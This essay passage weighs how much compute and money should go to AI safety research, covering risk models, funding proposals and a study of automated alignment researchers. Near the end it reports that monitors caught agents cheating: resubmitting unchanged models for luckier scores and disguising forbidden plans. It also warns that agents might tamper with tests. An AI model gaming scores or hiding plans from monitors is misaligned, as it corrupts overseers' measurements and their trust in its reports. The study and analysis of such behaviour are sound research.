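At a 14.8% share, the formula gives 1.36, so almost three times the baseline compute makes learning 36% faster. Safety research then halves the danger from AI at any given level of capability about every six months, instead of about every eight months at the baseline share of 5%.

If the extra compute comes from customers, safety research can get at most 14.8% of all compute throughout the period without making customers lose more than 11.5% of the value of their service. At that share, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. It falls to 51% if safety's share starts at more than a third and drops back to 5% by the middle of the development process. Knowledge gained early protects people for longer, and customers lose less early on because the models are weaker and there is less compute to take from them.

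The improvement depends on how productive safety research is, and Gan had no measurement of that either. He chose a value at which a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, based on his reading of another judgement by the AI Futures Project. If safety research is a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers are the same, the probability of catastrophe in the starting scenario is 97.9%, and giving safety 14.5% of the compute lowers it only to 96.8%. Like Jones, Gan can show what follows from an assumption about effectiveness, but not which assumption is right.

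The 11.5% limit on customers' losses is also a choice. With a limit of 34.5%, the best plan Gan found also takes some compute from capability research, mostly at the start, and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 34%. With a limit of 69.1%, the best plan found lowers it to 21%. The model can help a regulator find a good plan for a given limit, but it doesn't show how high the limit should be.

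Gan mainly asks whether the compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but customers then wait longer for the finished system. Customers are the better source if the compute freed when capability research ends can serve them immediately, because delay then hurts them a lot. If they couldn't use that freed compute, some of the compute for safety should come from capability research. Capability research is also the better source if it starts with more than 64% of all compute, since it can then give some up with little delay.

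Gan applies this to Anthropic, whose accounts imply that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. Based on that figure, the company should fund additional safety work by slowing capability research. But the 73% includes compute for free users and for the company's own use of its models, so the share spent on research could be below 64%.

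### One third of AI research budgets

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that AI was advancing quickly towards systems that could cause extreme harm, while researchers still didn't know how to make such systems honest, understand how they work or test them reliably for dangerous abilities. They had estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety.

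These are good reasons to spend much more than 3%, but they don't show that the share should be a third rather than a tenth or a half. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues described a third as comparable to what funders spend on capabilities, so the figure reflects their view of priorities. Like any fixed share, it would also require a company that doubles its spending on capability research to double its safety spending, even if it has no more good safety projects to fund.

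If half of Anthropic's compute spending goes on research, raising safety's share from 6% to a third would increase its cost from about $1.2 billion to about $6.6 billion a year.

### Minimum shares of compute

More recent proposals set minimum shares of compute instead of money. The AI Futures Project suggests "compute floors," which would guarantee minimum shares for customers and for published safety research. These floors would limit AI development at least as much as they would fund safety. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes the project's example, which reserves 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety. That leaves 5% for capability research, a tenth of its share in Gan's starting scenario. In Gan's model, progress depends on the square root of compute, so this cut would slow capability research to about a third of its former pace.

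If companies had to publish their safety research, rivals could use the findings, so the public would get more from the same compute, and outsiders could check whether the work has anything to do with safety. But some safety research would help attackers if published, and a rule that counts only published work might discourage companies from doing it.

IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a conditional version in which the government would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from that research to serving customers or to making automated research safer. This would avoid slowing companies before there is evidence of danger, but it depends on someone noticing the danger in time.

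Any such rule needs a reliable way to tell safety research from capability research. A cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but the same training run could serve safety or capability research. Anthropic's 6% figure relied on rough labels. The voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 avoids the problem because, as Gan points out, it doesn't specify how much compute should go to safety research.

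### Could the field use more money?

People who doubt that more money would help often point to the shortage of able researchers. On the scale of Jones's figures, they are right. One per cent of US GDP would pay for about 480,000 researchers at $600,000 each, while McAleese counted 620 technical staff in 2025. If the field grew by 35% a year, the faster of the suggested rates, it would take 22 years to reach that size, which is longer than Jones's ten-year period of danger.

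The objection is much weaker for the amounts companies might realistically add. The leading developers employ roughly 5,000 AI researchers, and moving a tenth of them to safety research would almost double the technical safety field. Many already know how to train and study large models, so they would need less supervision than students. But if budgets grew faster than the number of people who can lead a project, some of the money would only raise salaries or pay for poor work.

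Funders also can't easily tell good work from poor work. Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks improve whenever models become more capable, so a better score may have nothing to do with safety spending. Gan thinks that testing his model would require measuring how much particular pieces of safety work reduce the assessed danger, not counting papers or completed tests. This uncertainty makes a precise target such as 25% or a third hard to defend. But it doesn't show that the next project would fail, and it is a reason to spend some of the money on better measurement.

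Safety research can also speed up capability research, as human feedback did when it made chatbots more useful. Gan tests a case in which a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability compute. When safety gets 14.5% of the compute, this spillover speeds up capability research by about 2% and raises the probability of catastrophe from 58.1% to 58.7%, which removes little of the benefit. But the one-fifth figure is also an assumption, and some safety research might advance capability far more.

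Disagreement about the risk itself matters more. To be worthwhile, a $1 billion safety project would have to remove 0.003% of the risk for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1%, and 0.03% for a sceptic who puts it at 0.1%. The sceptic could reasonably reject Jones's trillions and still approve a few billion dollars for well-chosen research. Someone who thinks the risk is effectively zero would approve none of this spending, though they might pay to prevent fraud or privacy violations, which the model leaves out.

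Safety research that takes compute from capability research also delays the benefits of AI, which makes it harder to say how much is enough. Platypus Economics gives the example of AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of catastrophe. After 40 years people would be about 45 times richer, but there would be a one-in-three chance that the catastrophe had happened. Some standard assumptions about how much people value wealth make this a good bet, and cures for disease would make it better. Jones's spending model doesn't address this tradeoff because it assumes that AI will arrive anyway. His results therefore support paying for safety out of consumption, but they don't show how much slower AI should advance.

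### Automated safety researchers

The shortage of researchers would matter less if AI systems could do the work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested this on ten known faults in language models. The faults included deceiving users, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak.

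For each fault, four AI agents surveyed the published research. Five more, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then tried to train the fault out of a small open model. Each agent proposed a method, wrote it up and submitted its code to an automated monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents could read one another's findings before trying again, and they continued for up to 48 hours or until their results stopped improving.

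The scoring made it hard to succeed by accident. A method scored zero overall unless it improved every benchmark, and the program rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each fault completely hidden from them.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults, including on the hidden benchmarks, and that also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But in two comparisons on models that agree too readily with users, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

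Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people had to submit a method without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs and were scored on the best of about 150 attempts. In a separate test, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

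An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The $960 excludes the chips for training the small models and the work of building and checking the benchmarks, which people still had to oversee.

The agents also did well on a model close to the commercial frontier. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on alignment, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. It needed only about 2,400 training examples. The score covers just the ten faults, so it doesn't show that 60 hours can replace most of Anthropic's alignment work.

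### Compute as a measure of safety research

A company can now buy compute to get more safety research on faults that a benchmark can measure, and that increase won't show up in a count of its researchers. Anthropic probably already spends several times as much on safety compute as on safety staff. Being able to buy research this way also weakens the objection that the field couldn't use more money. If agents can turn another $100 million of compute into useful experiments, a company doesn't have to find another 167 researchers at $600,000 each.

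But much of the research that matters most has no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment includes many vague tasks whose results people can't easily check, such as judging from all the evidence whether a new model is safe. On these tasks, automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company might then believe it had solved alignment and release a dangerous model, even if none of its agents was trying to deceive it.

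Monitors in Chen and colleagues' study caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of these attempts produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success. But they warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the tests.

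Chen and colleagues also expect automated alignment research to progress more slowly than automated capability research on the hardest problems. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each experiment took half an hour. A fault that appears only after an AI system has worked alone for several days takes much longer to study, and nobody can write a benchmark for a fault they haven't thought of. The same agents could also speed up capability research, where success is often easier to measure. Companies might therefore need to give safety research a larger share of compute just for it to progress as fast as capability research.

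Compute is therefore becoming a better measure than headcount for research that a program can score. Progress on other research is limited by the number of people who can choose the right problem and recognise a wrong answer. A company that reported its safety compute would also need to report how many such people it employs and how much of the automated work they check.
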